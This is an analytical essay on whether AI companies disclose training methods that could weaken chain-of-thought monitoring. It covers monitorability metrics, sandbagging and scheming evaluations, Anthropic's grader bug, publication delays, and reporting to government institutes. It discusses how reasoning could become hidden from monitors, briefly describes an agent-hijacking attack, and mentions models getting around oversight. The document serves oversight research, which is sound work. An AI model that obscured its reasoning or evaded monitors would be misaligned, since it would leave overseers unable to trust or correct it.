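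The detection indicator is the share of harmful actions that get past the monitoring system in standard scenarios. A company would also explain how the monitor it tested differs from the one it uses in practice. Uplift is how much better a monitor performs when it reads the model's reasoning as well as watching its actions. If a monitor caught 60% of harmful actions without the reasoning and 85% with it, the uplift would be 25 percentage points. Uplift could shrink because the reasoning had become less informative or because monitoring of actions had improved, so it has to be read alongside the other indicators.

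The November version adds architectural details to the request for access and counts the two together as a fifth indicator. Davies and Bearman wanted to prevent false reassurance from a model that still writes a chain of thought but no longer needs it.

### Why the list leaves out most training methods

The researchers scored 21 candidate indicators from 1 to 5 for how informative each was, whether a method existed to measure it, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a company could collect it, and how likely companies were to agree. They then chose the indicators from among the candidates for each condition that monitoring depends on.

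| Candidate | Informative | Outsiders can verify | Total out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to the chain of thought | 5 | 5 | 22 |
| Details of the architecture | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Whether feedback trained the chain of thought | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Specifications of RL tasks | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Training pressure on the chain of thought | 5 | 1 | 12 |

Davies and Bearman describe training pressure as the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning. But they left it off their list, along with the other candidates about rewards, because outsiders couldn't check what a company said and the company would consider the information highly sensitive. The list therefore covers the architecture, test results, and the access needed to verify those results. It omits Greenblatt's question about training against the chain of thought.

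This is a sensible way to choose disclosures that companies might accept soon, but the verifiability score of 1 seems too low, because it is right only for someone who sees just the published documents. An evaluator working inside a company could inspect the code that computes rewards and search the training records, much as OpenAI did when it looked for graders that had seen reasoning. Davies and Bearman recommend that such evaluators repeat their audit, and they could also check a statement about rewards.

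The scores are rough. One researcher assigned them and another reviewed them, and the two researchers defined only the ends of each scale. About ten outside researchers, some at leading AI companies, said whether the top scores seemed reasonable. A difference of one or two points therefore means little, but the ten-point gap between access and training pressure is harder to dismiss.

### What the audit found

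Davies and Bearman compared the list with what three companies had made public by mid-October 2026. They rated all three "partial" on access and architecture, naturalness, faithfulness and detection, and "full" on uplift, although the companies' disclosures differed.

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Would "generally seek" to tell evaluators about an architecture if "highly relevant" | Has not categorically confirmed the reported architecture of GPT-6 Astra | May give evaluators raw reasoning where proportionate |
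| Naturalness | Reports legibility by its own definition | Reports legibility by its own definition | Reports legibility in line with the proposed measure |
| Faithfulness | Scores for "unfaithful thinking" in an automated audit | Its own tests, in system cards | Research papers, but nothing systematic in framework reports |
| Detection | Several sets of adversarial tests | Combined scores without an adversary, separate scores with one | Tests in simulated and internal codebases, and with traps for the model |
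| Uplift | Monitors with and without the reasoning | Monitors given actions, reasoning or both | Monitors given actions, reasoning or both |

Davies and Bearman conclude that companies could feasibly report the full list, because each indicator has been reported by at least one company. This slightly overstates their own ratings, in which four of the five indicators are not fully reported by any company. Readers also cannot use the figures to rank the companies, which use different tasks, conditions and measures even for uplift.

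Some of this results from the framework's design. Researchers consulted on the framework advised against prescribing particular tests, so each company may choose its own. Companies can then adopt better methods as they appear, and they have less reason to train a model to do well on one known test. But the results are hard to compare, which is why Korbak and colleagues had asked for standard evaluations. A common test alongside each company's own would solve much of the problem. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, which could choose such a test.

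### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of how it calculates a monitorability score. The suite it used for GPT-5.4 Thinking contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, another model, the monitor, tries to infer something about the tested model's behaviour. OpenAI summarizes the results with a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and clears 90% of the harmless ones would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero, because it would clear none of the harmless cases.

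Some of the evaluations involve an intervention, such as adding a hint to a problem. The model attempts each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without it, and the effect of the hint is the difference in how often some target behaviour occurs. If the hint has no effect, the monitor has nothing to detect. OpenAI originally kept every problem with a positive measured effect. Guan and colleagues found that this added a lot of noise, because about half of problems with no real effect will show a positive one by chance.

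Their solution was to use 18 attempts from each set to decide whether a problem qualifies and the other 12 to calculate the score. A problem qualifies only if its measured effect is more than 1.96 times the standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance. Suppose the target behaviour appears in 3 of 18 attempts without the hint and 9 of 18 with it. The effect is 0.33 and the threshold is 0.29, so the problem qualifies. If the behaviour appeared in 5 attempts without the hint, the effect would be 0.22 and the threshold 0.31, so the problem would not qualify. The score uses separate attempts because a problem that qualified by chance is unlikely to show as large an effect in them.

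This changed OpenAI's earlier finding that monitorability appeared to fall during a large RL run, as measured by an evaluation of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Under the new rule, too few problems qualified in the later part of the run for OpenAI to report a score. Guan and colleagues also inspected examples and concluded that the decline had come from noise. The correction is statistically sound, but without a score for the later part of the run, it does not show that monitorability held steady.

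GPT-5.4 Thinking scored somewhat lower overall than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking. Its largest declines were on a memory evaluation and a scheming evaluation. OpenAI reviewed examples by hand and attributed much of both declines to faulty grading. In the memory evaluation, the model's reasoning often mentioned a hint and appeared to use it. The monitor flagged this, but the grader counted the flag as a false alarm because the hint hadn't visibly changed the answer. OpenAI could not fully rule out that the model was overstating its use of the hint.

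OpenAI said it would leave both evaluations out of future cards until it had improved them. Its explanation is specific and plausible, but only OpenAI could see the examples behind it. The decision also interrupts the published results for the two evaluations on which the model did worst. OpenAI could have kept publishing the flawed scores next to the corrected ones, so readers could see how much of the decline disappeared.

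The same card includes a test of chain-of-thought controllability, with more than 13,000 tasks that require a model to change its reasoning in arbitrary ways, such as writing only in lowercase. For chains of thought 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 0.2%. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning from a monitor. It later reported substantially higher controllability for GPT-6 Astra.

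Outsiders have checked the measure more than the results. Redwood Research read OpenAI's paper on it and found no major problems with the method. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the datasets and the code for calculating the score, leaving out evaluations that depend on private or restricted data. Other companies can use these to test their own models. But as Davies and Bearman point out, a third party can't reproduce a company's scores without the raw reasoning.

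### OpenAI's practices and promises

Unlike a score, which describes one model, a statement of practice covers how a company trains its models in general. Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI aims "to avoid applying strong optimization pressure directly to chains-of-thought". This is an aim, and it does not rule out weak or indirect pressure.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for RL training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of them is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This guideline is more precise, because an inspector could check what information a grader received. But OpenAI presented the guidelines as best practices that it expected to revise, and described the safety cases behind them (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) as an "aspirational north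 star". The guidelines also cover only RL, so a company could follow them and still train a later model on an earlier one's reasoning by other means. Zvi thought that fully implementing the guidelines would put the field far ahead of where it was, but he did not know whether that would be enough.

OpenAI stated in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's own governance, and the word "may" leaves open which decisions will be reviewed.

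OpenAI has also promised to include monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models (Guan and colleagues, April 2026). It added results to older cards as well, going back to o3. The promise holds "as long as CoT monitorability remains an important layer" in OpenAI's safety strategy, and the company decides when that stops being true. OpenAI kept the promise with GPT-6 Astra even though the results were bad, then released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman take the release as a sign that bad publicity alone may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

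News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026 for industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI suggested locating the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It published a history of its own models' perplexity, but the figures come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A new way of reasoning could therefore make a model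 much more capable while its perplexity barely changed.

### Anthropic's admitted errors and Risk Reports

Anthropic's most informative statement about its training methods is its admission that its reward code had mistakenly had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of RL episodes. Anthropic also disclosed the kinds of task affected and named the other models involved. An outside researcher can use those facts to decide which transcripts to trust less. A general assurance that Anthropic doesn't train on the reasoning would have been less useful, and in this case false. But Anthropic found and described the fault itself, so outsiders depended on its investigation for the 8% figure.

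Anthropic's recent system cards also include measurements of its models' reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's automated audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. Claude Mythos 5.1 was slightly better than Mythos Preview at controlling its chain of thought when Anthropic used the most effective prompt. Anthropic made these measurements itself, using its own definitions.

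Version 3.0 of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect in February 2026 and is built partly around published Risk Reports. Anthropic plans to use these reports to describe a new check on its training. The company would review a representative sample of post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's Constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For now, the goal covers its main models. Anthropic says it will later work to include others in high-stakes use, such as internal models it uses for evaluations.

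This comes closer to method-level disclosure than a monitorability score does, because the reviewer would look at the rewards. However, Anthropic commits to describing the review process, not to publishing the rewards. It also limits the goal to inconsistencies that Claude can detect, so an Anthropic model would play a large part in checking Anthropic's training. Such a review might easily miss a fault like the one behind the 8% figure, because the written instructions for a reward can be entirely consistent with the Constitution while a bug gives the grader text it shouldn't see. To catch that, a reviewer would also have to inspect the grader's inputs.

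In October 2026, the outside organization METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. For an earlier report on sabotage, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents and answered its questions in writing and in conversation (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). This let METR test the company's reasoning against some evidence that the public never saw.

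### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Frontier safety frameworks mostly deal with dangerous capabilities, which helps explain why they contain so little about training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, describes how the company used published research, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgment to look for ways the model could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. Readers can use this description to assess the company's estimate of the danger, but not to tell whether older monitoring research applies to Gemini 3 Pro.

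Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, has much more about monitorability. Davies and Bearman quote its statement that monitoring the model is "more challenging compared to past models", although the reasoning remains "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". After accounting for the length of the reasoning, the company found that Argon was no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its chain of thought. These are the company's own results, and they don't show what made the model harder to monitor. A change in architecture, different rewards and greater capability would each call for a different response from researchers.

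In September 2026, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, two senior researchers at Google DeepMind, called for closer scrutiny of training practices that might encourage opaque reasoning. They also called for developers to demonstrate that any departure from written reasoning does not make models harder to monitor. Under such a requirement, a company would have to identify the departure before it could provide the evidence.

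Davies and Bearman did not audit Meta or xAI. The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had one co-author from Meta and none from xAI. When Greenblatt made his request later that year, xAI had not said whether it trained against the chain of thought.

### Models that only the company uses

System cards usually accompany a release, so they can miss a model that a company uses only internally. OpenAI made an exception in July 2026 by voluntarily disclosing problems with such a model, at a time of its own choosing. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that had failed in ways OpenAI's earlier tests did not capture. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring before restoring limited use.

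Charnock and colleagues propose more regular reporting on models that help build or run a company's AI systems, for example by writing research code or generating training data. Companies would report each model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. The reports would include scores for monitorability and faithfulness, and say whether the company had tried to train or prompt the model to fool its monitors. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would see the sensitive details. Companies would update capability scores with each major internal model or every 90 days, whichever came first.

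Two of the proposal's questions would reveal something about training methods, though it doesn't ask companies to describe their rewards or architectures. One is whether an internal model is a variant of a public one, which would help outsiders infer what safety training it had received. A company could answer this question privately at first and publish the answer after a short delay. The other is what share of changes to the company's training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how. That figure would help outsiders judge how likely the company was to notice an error like the ones at Anthropic and OpenAI.

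Redwood Research's proposal for externally verified architecture reports would also cover capable internal models and fill part of the gap that Charnock and colleagues leave.

Some reporting on internal use is already compulsory. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models and to submit quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for reports on how a company has used a model, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues note that neither specifies which facts about internal models a company must disclose. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under the Californian and European laws. The framework covers externally deployed models and extends to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A company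 could therefore use a new architecture internally for months and satisfy these requirements with a general account of its risks, without outside researchers learning that the architecture exists.

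## Publishing methods at once, after a delay or in part

A promise to publish new methods by a set date would limit how long a company could keep them secret. Publishing at once would give outside researchers the most time to study a method, but competitors would get it just as quickly. Under delayed publication, a company keeps a method to itself for a fixed period and then describes it publicly. How much this helps researchers depends on what starts the period, how long it lasts, what the company may leave out and who may read the description early.

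### When the delay begins

Suppose a company begins its first large training run with a new method on 1 January. It starts using the model internally on 1 April, releases it on 1 July, and releases its next model the following 1 January. The table shows how long before or after the next model's release researchers would read about the method.

| Event that starts the delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
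|---|---|---|---|
| First large training run | 9 months before | 6 months before | Same day |
| Internal use | 6 months before | 3 months before | 3 months after |
| Public release | 3 months before | Same day | 6 months after |

The same six-month delay could leave researchers with six months, three months or no time at all, depending on when it starts. Release is the easiest starting point for outsiders to check, but it leaves researchers the least time. A training run is harder to use, because outsiders can't see it begin and companies run many small experiments that come to nothing. Redwood Research's near-frontier threshold would exclude the small experiments, but outsiders would still depend on the company's records and staff for the date.

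A model's release date can be disputed. Google DeepMind made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available as a "preview" and published a six-page model card three weeks later. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the lawmakers thought the delay broke a commitment the company had made at a summit. That dispute was about a safety report and a three-week gap, but the same ambiguity could delay an account of a training method for much longer, because a company could leave a widely used model in preview and maintain that the disclosure period had not yet begun.

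Some models may never be released to the public. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that if automated AI research produced extremely powerful systems within a few months, companies might want to do it in secret. The essay also lists reasons they might fail, including that employees might leak the secret and that the systems might need to train on interactions with customers. If the delay before publication started only at a model's release, the methods behind a model that stayed inside the company would never have to be published, so a workable norm would need to start the delay at internal use or earlier.

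A fixed delay also becomes less useful as companies release models more often. If the company in the example brought its next model forward to October, a six-month delay counted from internal use would leave researchers no time before the release. The company could instead promise to publish at least three months before it releases another model trained with the method.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

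OpenAI disclosed only part of its training method when it announced o1, a reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* explained that large-scale RL had taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, and included charts showing that its accuracy rose with more RL and with more time to think. OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the reward or the training data, and gave no date for doing so. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons.

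The announcement included one statement about method that mattered for safety. OpenAI wrote that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts freely, so it could not train "any policy compliance or user preferences" onto the chain of thought. Researchers had to guess most other details of the method. A week later, Friedland (2024) reported in a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that observers thought OpenAI had trained o1 on step-by-step reasoning written by people.

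In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI's announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training a reasoning model without such examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. DeepSeek made the first, R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to a pretrained model, and the second, R1, through a longer process meant to produce more readable and generally useful answers. The paper couldn't show how OpenAI had trained o1, but it gave outsiders a working method to study.

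For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer points for a correct result and for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compared each answer's score with those of the other 15:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here rᵢ is the score of answer i, and Aᵢ, its advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose an answer gets one point for using the tags correctly and one for having the right result. If all 16 answers use the tags correctly and four have the right result, those four score 2 and the others score 1. The correct answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. The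 algorithm limits how far one update can move the model and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero's average score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The description of the rewards is the most useful part for safety researchers. R1-Zero earned points only for correct results and tags, so training put no direct pressure on the content of its reasoning. The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore rewarded R1 for the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the intended language, although this slightly reduced performance.

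DeepSeek also trained R1 to be harmless, using a reward model that scored the whole response, including the reasoning. It had trained that reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. For helpfulness, DeepSeek scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

DeepSeek had therefore trained R1 against its chain of thought, in the sense Ryan Greenblatt later asked companies to disclose, and had published the fact. So if an outside researcher finds few harmful plans in R1's reasoning, training may have removed the plans from the text without removing the tendency to act on them. The researcher can compare R1's reasoning with that of R1-Zero, which never received the harmlessness reward. The two models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean experiment, but without the paper a researcher might not know to make the comparison.

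DeepSeek released the models themselves, along with smaller ones trained on R1's outputs, so outsiders with modest hardware could also study long chains of thought. Outsiders did not have every detail in January 2025, and DeepSeek later expanded the paper.

If OpenAI had promised to publish o1's method six months after announcing the model, its account would have appeared in March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek published its method for R1. A three-month delay would have ended in December, about a month before DeepSeek's publication. The longer delay would have protected much less of OpenAI's lead than seemed likely in September. Outsiders could still have learned from OpenAI's account in March, because R1's rewards don't show which rewards OpenAI used. Researchers had a method to study in January only because DeepSeek, a competitor, chose to publish its own.

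### What to leave out and who reads early

Some details in DeepSeek's paper, such as the learning rate and how DeepSeek split its data into batches, would help competitors reproduce the training but matter much less to safety researchers. Safety researchers have more use for knowing what DeepSeek rewarded, whether any grader read the model's reasoning and, if so, at which stage of training. A company could publish these facts when it releases a model and hold back the details that mainly help competitors.

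The amount of training is harder to classify. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's second RL stage, because it found that more steps could lead the model to exploit flaws in the reward. That figure helps outsiders judge how much pressure the harmlessness reward put on the reasoning, but it also helps competitors avoid running too many steps. OpenAI withheld a comparable figure from its account of accidentally grading chains of thought. If a company alone decides what to redact, it will probably remove such figures. An outside reader with the full text could at least check whether an omission changes the conclusions about safety.

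Companies could also let a few researchers read the full account during the delay, so they can start testing early. A METR evaluator describes the drawbacks of a similar arrangement in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post. While METR prepared its Frontier Risk Report, companies could redact the information they had shared with it. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss everything that went into the report. Once METR could talk to more people, they raised many considerations that the small group had missed.

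METR also had to explain in advance how each question related to misalignment. It could ask about a specific concern, such as an architecture that reasons outside text, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Early readers under these restrictions can check for problems they already suspect, but are much less likely to find one that nobody has thought of. This is a serious limitation when the method is new.

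### Capabilities and goals without methods

In October 2024 Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a form of disclosure that would leave training methods secret. They had disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor had just vetoed, and were looking for measures they could both support. The Foundation for American Innovation published their framework, in which they suggested that companies could adopt the measures voluntarily or governments could require them.

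A company would inform the public when it first observed a major new capability, as defined by its own safety plan. The federal government's AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Companies would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and their safety cases, with sensitive parts removed. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases. Employees who reported extreme risks or violations of the law would be protected from retaliation.

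The announcement would come early, because a company may observe a capability long before it releases a model. But it would do little to help researchers decide which old findings to recheck. In the case of o1, the public might have heard sooner that an unnamed company's model reasoned far better than earlier ones, but not that RL on the chain of thought had caused the improvement.

Publishing the goals of training wouldn't fill this gap. Anthropic has published the constitution it uses in training Claude, but nobody could have learned from it that a fault had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning. Safety cases are more promising. If a company argued that a model was safe because monitors could read its reasoning, it would have to explain why training had left that reasoning informative. But the company might consider this explanation sensitive enough to redact.

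### Opening the research itself

Kokotajlo later supported a much more radical plan. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he said its first principle was buying time and its second was total research transparency. The plan comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI development jointly and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists Kokotajlo as one of six authors, who call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

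The plan compares several ways to handle research secrets, all of which assume the agreement between the two governments. Each government must be able to verify how the other's companies use their computing power without trusting them. A company acting alone could not create these conditions, so the schemes are not voluntary norms, but they show what complete disclosure of methods would involve.

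Under *total research transparency*, the authors' preferred option, the public could see nearly all research on leading models as it happened. Companies would develop models in dedicated research datacentres, which would sort their information into three databases:

- An opaque internal database would hold model weights, the numerical states of running models, and some datasets and training settings. No person could view it directly, including the company's own researchers.
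- A transparent internal database would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the models' chains of thought. People could consult it directly only from inside the site's security boundary.
- A public database would record everything that entered or left the datacentre.

Anyone could request material from the transparent internal database, and anything sent out would also go into the public one. To make it harder to steal model weights, the datacentre would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and auction the capacity. A megabyte holds more text than most books, so descriptions of algorithms would get out easily. Weights are far larger, so the limit would slow their theft but not prevent it. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would take about 12 days to transfer. The authors treat the limit as one layer of defence among several.

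Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the datacentre, run experiments on partly trained models and watch how training progressed. In principle, a researcher could therefore test during training whether a new reward was making a model's reasoning harder to monitor.

*Filtered transparency* would disclose much less. Researchers would work inside a secure site, with American and Chinese auditors who could see enough to judge safety. The auditors would report on the models' capabilities and the safety-relevant features of their architectures, and both sides would approve and perhaps redact the reports before release. Weights could leave the site for the datacentres that serve customers, and researchers could go home. Scientists elsewhere would have to trust the people inside to notice mistaken assumptions in a safety case. The scheme could range from nearly total transparency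 to almost none, depending on how heavily the two sides redacted the reports.

The paper also discusses *algorithmic security*, in which researchers and auditors would have to stay on site and could not communicate with anyone outside. Confinement this strict would be necessary because people can memorize an algorithm or hide secret data in an ordinary-looking report. The remaining option it discusses is to ban research that needs large amounts of computing power, which would leave few new methods to disclose.

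| Scheme | What outside scientists learn about methods | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything, immediately | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Whatever the approved reports contain | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing | About 14% |

The authors call these percentages very rough best guesses, say they aren't security experts, and invite people who are to make their own forecasts. The estimate for total transparency is below 100% partly because some progress comes from large datasets, which would be harder to take out than an architecture. The estimate for filtered transparency is high because researchers would remember the ideas they had seen. If the guesses are about right, hiding research from the public would prevent only another 20 percentage points of leakage and would remove most outside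 scrutiny. However, the percentages don't measure harm, and those 20 points could include the one method a hostile project most needed.

### Helping rivals and covert projects

The main objection to publishing methods is that competitors and hostile governments can use them. Under the AI 2040 plan, leaked methods could also help a covert project, in which a government or company secretly trains advanced models in violation of the agreement. Better algorithms would let such a project achieve more with the chips it had hidden.

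The authors accept that more algorithms would leak under their preferred scheme, but consider bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. If methods stayed secret, officials would depend on advice from the companies they were regulating, whose staff have a conflict of interest. If research were public, academics and rival companies could check a safety case and point out its errors. The authors also think that protecting algorithms against a determined state is extremely difficult, so secrecy would achieve less than its supporters expect. Some of them had forecast in AI 2027 that highly valuable algorithmic secrets would leak. Their main protection against leaks is for the two governments to slow the search for new algorithms, so that there are fewer secrets to steal.

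The team is less confident about covert projects than this reply might suggest. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about such projects and remain substantially uncertain. The team also acknowledges that total transparency could discourage some safety research. A company might avoid testing its models for misbehaviour if it could never keep an embarrassing result private.

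Much of their reply depends on the international agreement, because without a limit on new algorithms, a competitor could put a published method straight into its next model. This is especially worrying when the method makes models harder to monitor. Publication could spread it to companies that would not have found it themselves, and nobody can withdraw a method once others know it. The authors argue that sharing everything would weaken the incentive to race for such methods, but a company that publishes alone would not get this benefit, which requires all the leading companies to share.

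For a voluntary norm, publishing some details at release and a full account later therefore seems better than publishing everything at once. Researchers can learn that a model's depth has tripled, or that a grader read its reasoning, without receiving instructions for building the model. The METR evaluator thinks a limited system based on third-party audits is more likely than total transparency, which would require companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States to give up much of its lead over China. But the evaluator warns that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether AI systems deserve trust.

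### Companies' own publication rules

Google DeepMind has reportedly delayed publication to protect its commercial position. At the start of April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists in reporting that the company had tightened its rules on publishing research, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), describes a six-month embargo on certain papers and a rule that papers need several approvals before publication.

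ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* gives a slightly different account, in which management sometimes delayed papers for up to six months and blocked others entirely. The blocked papers contained sensitive information about the Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. These articles all draw on the Financial Times story, so their agreement on the main points doesn't independently confirm them.

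If the reports are accurate, the six-month hold would do little for safety researchers, because Google DeepMind is most likely to permanently block papers on how it builds Gemini, which are among the most useful to them. Unflattering results can also be safety results. The rules evidently don't stop all such work, since in 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind published both the opaque serial depth measure and the unflattering upper figure for DiffusionGemma.

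A company's internal embargo also differs from a promise to publish, because outsiders usually don't know that a paper is waiting and can't object if it is still unpublished when the six months are over. When a company releases a model, it could announce that it has withheld a method and will describe it by a particular date, so that outsiders can check whether it does. OpenAI could have done this by adding one sentence to its announcement of o1.

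## Confidential disclosure to government institutes

A company that won't publish a new training method might still describe it in confidence to a government, without revealing it to competitors. Officials who test advanced models could then adapt their tests before a model trained with the method is released. The main recipients would be the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department. The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. Most of the events below happened while it was CAISI. Both institutes already test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, so a company could report a new method to people it already works with.

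### From agreement to publication

A company and an institute first sign an agreement, which in the United States has been a memorandum of understanding. The company then gives the institute a model, sometimes with nonpublic documents or tools. The institute's staff test the model and report privately to the company, which decides what to change. Either side may later publish an account of the work.

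OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI's staff used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf online, to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that at first seemed useless because of other protections. They then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The work took place in July 2025, and OpenAI described it publicly in September.

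This sequence suits security flaws because the company must act, and secrecy protects users until it does. With a new training method, the people who most need to act may be outside researchers whose findings no longer hold. A private report to an institute helps them only if the institute can share some of it with them.

### Proposals for reporting methods to governments

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposed that companies tell governments about their current and upcoming training runs, including the architecture, computing power, data, human feedback, training objectives (such as reward functions) and training techniques. A government with this information would know whether a new model ran its layers in a loop, and could probably tell whether any grader was meant to read the model's reasoning.

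Only government bodies would receive these details. Other companies and independent experts would receive information about risks, harms and safeguards, such as test results and incident reports. An incident report would describe what the model did but leave out its architecture and training methods. An outside researcher might therefore learn that a monitor had begun to miss misbehaviour without learning that a new architecture was the cause.

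Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. A technique for aligning a model, for example, is both part of the model's development and a safeguard, so it isn't clear whether outside experts should hear about it. The same problem would arise with an architecture that weakens monitoring. Officials could share at least some of it if they treated it as a risk, but would keep it to themselves if they treated it as a fact about development.

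The proposal does not specify when a company would report a new method. The company might report it a set number of days before or after deploying a model, or when the model reaches some level of capability or risk. A threshold based on capability alone would not cover a method that made a model's reasoning harder to read without making the model more capable. The phrase "upcoming training runs" suggests that at least some reports would come before training, which would give an institute the most time to prepare.

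Kolt and colleagues also proposed incentives for companies to take part. Only companies that contributed information would receive the shared reports on risks and safeguards. Contributors could remove their names from damaging reports before other companies and outside experts saw them, although readers might still guess the source. They might also limit some information to particular government bodies. To make their promises more credible, companies could pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith.

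Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, is clearer about when companies should disclose but asks them to share much less about their methods. The paper builds on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to share details too sensitive for the public with trusted actors, including their home governments.

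Before a large training run began, a company would report eight things:

- when it expected training to start and finish;
- how much computing power it expected to use;
- what the pretraining data contained, such as biological sequences;
- how capable and risky it expected the model to be;
- how it would watch for new capabilities and risks during training;
- where the computing cluster was, who owned it and how it got its power;
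- how the company protected the training run from theft and sabotage;
- which internal and outside teams would test the model, and how long they would have.

Belfield weighs whether each item should go to the public or only to trusted actors. For example, a company might say publicly that its security was good enough to meet its commitments, and tell only its home government exactly which protections it used. Companies could name outside teams publicly with little risk, because they already do so in system cards after training. Belfield argues that reporting would take little work, since a company must already know these things before it starts an expensive training run.

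The eight items do not include the architecture or the training technique, but officials might notice a new method indirectly. Belfield suggests comparing the expected capability with the length of the run, the computing power and the amount of data, because these usually rise together. If a company expected a large jump in capability from a run no bigger than its last one, an official could ask what had changed, and an honest answer might disclose a new method. However, this comparison would not reveal a method that moved reasoning out of text while capability rose at the usual rate.

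A better rule would combine the two proposals by requiring companies to report architecture and rewards to an institute before each large training run and to update the report afterwards. Anthropic gave its reward code access to the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview without planning to, so a report written before training would not have mentioned this access.

### What companies give the institutes

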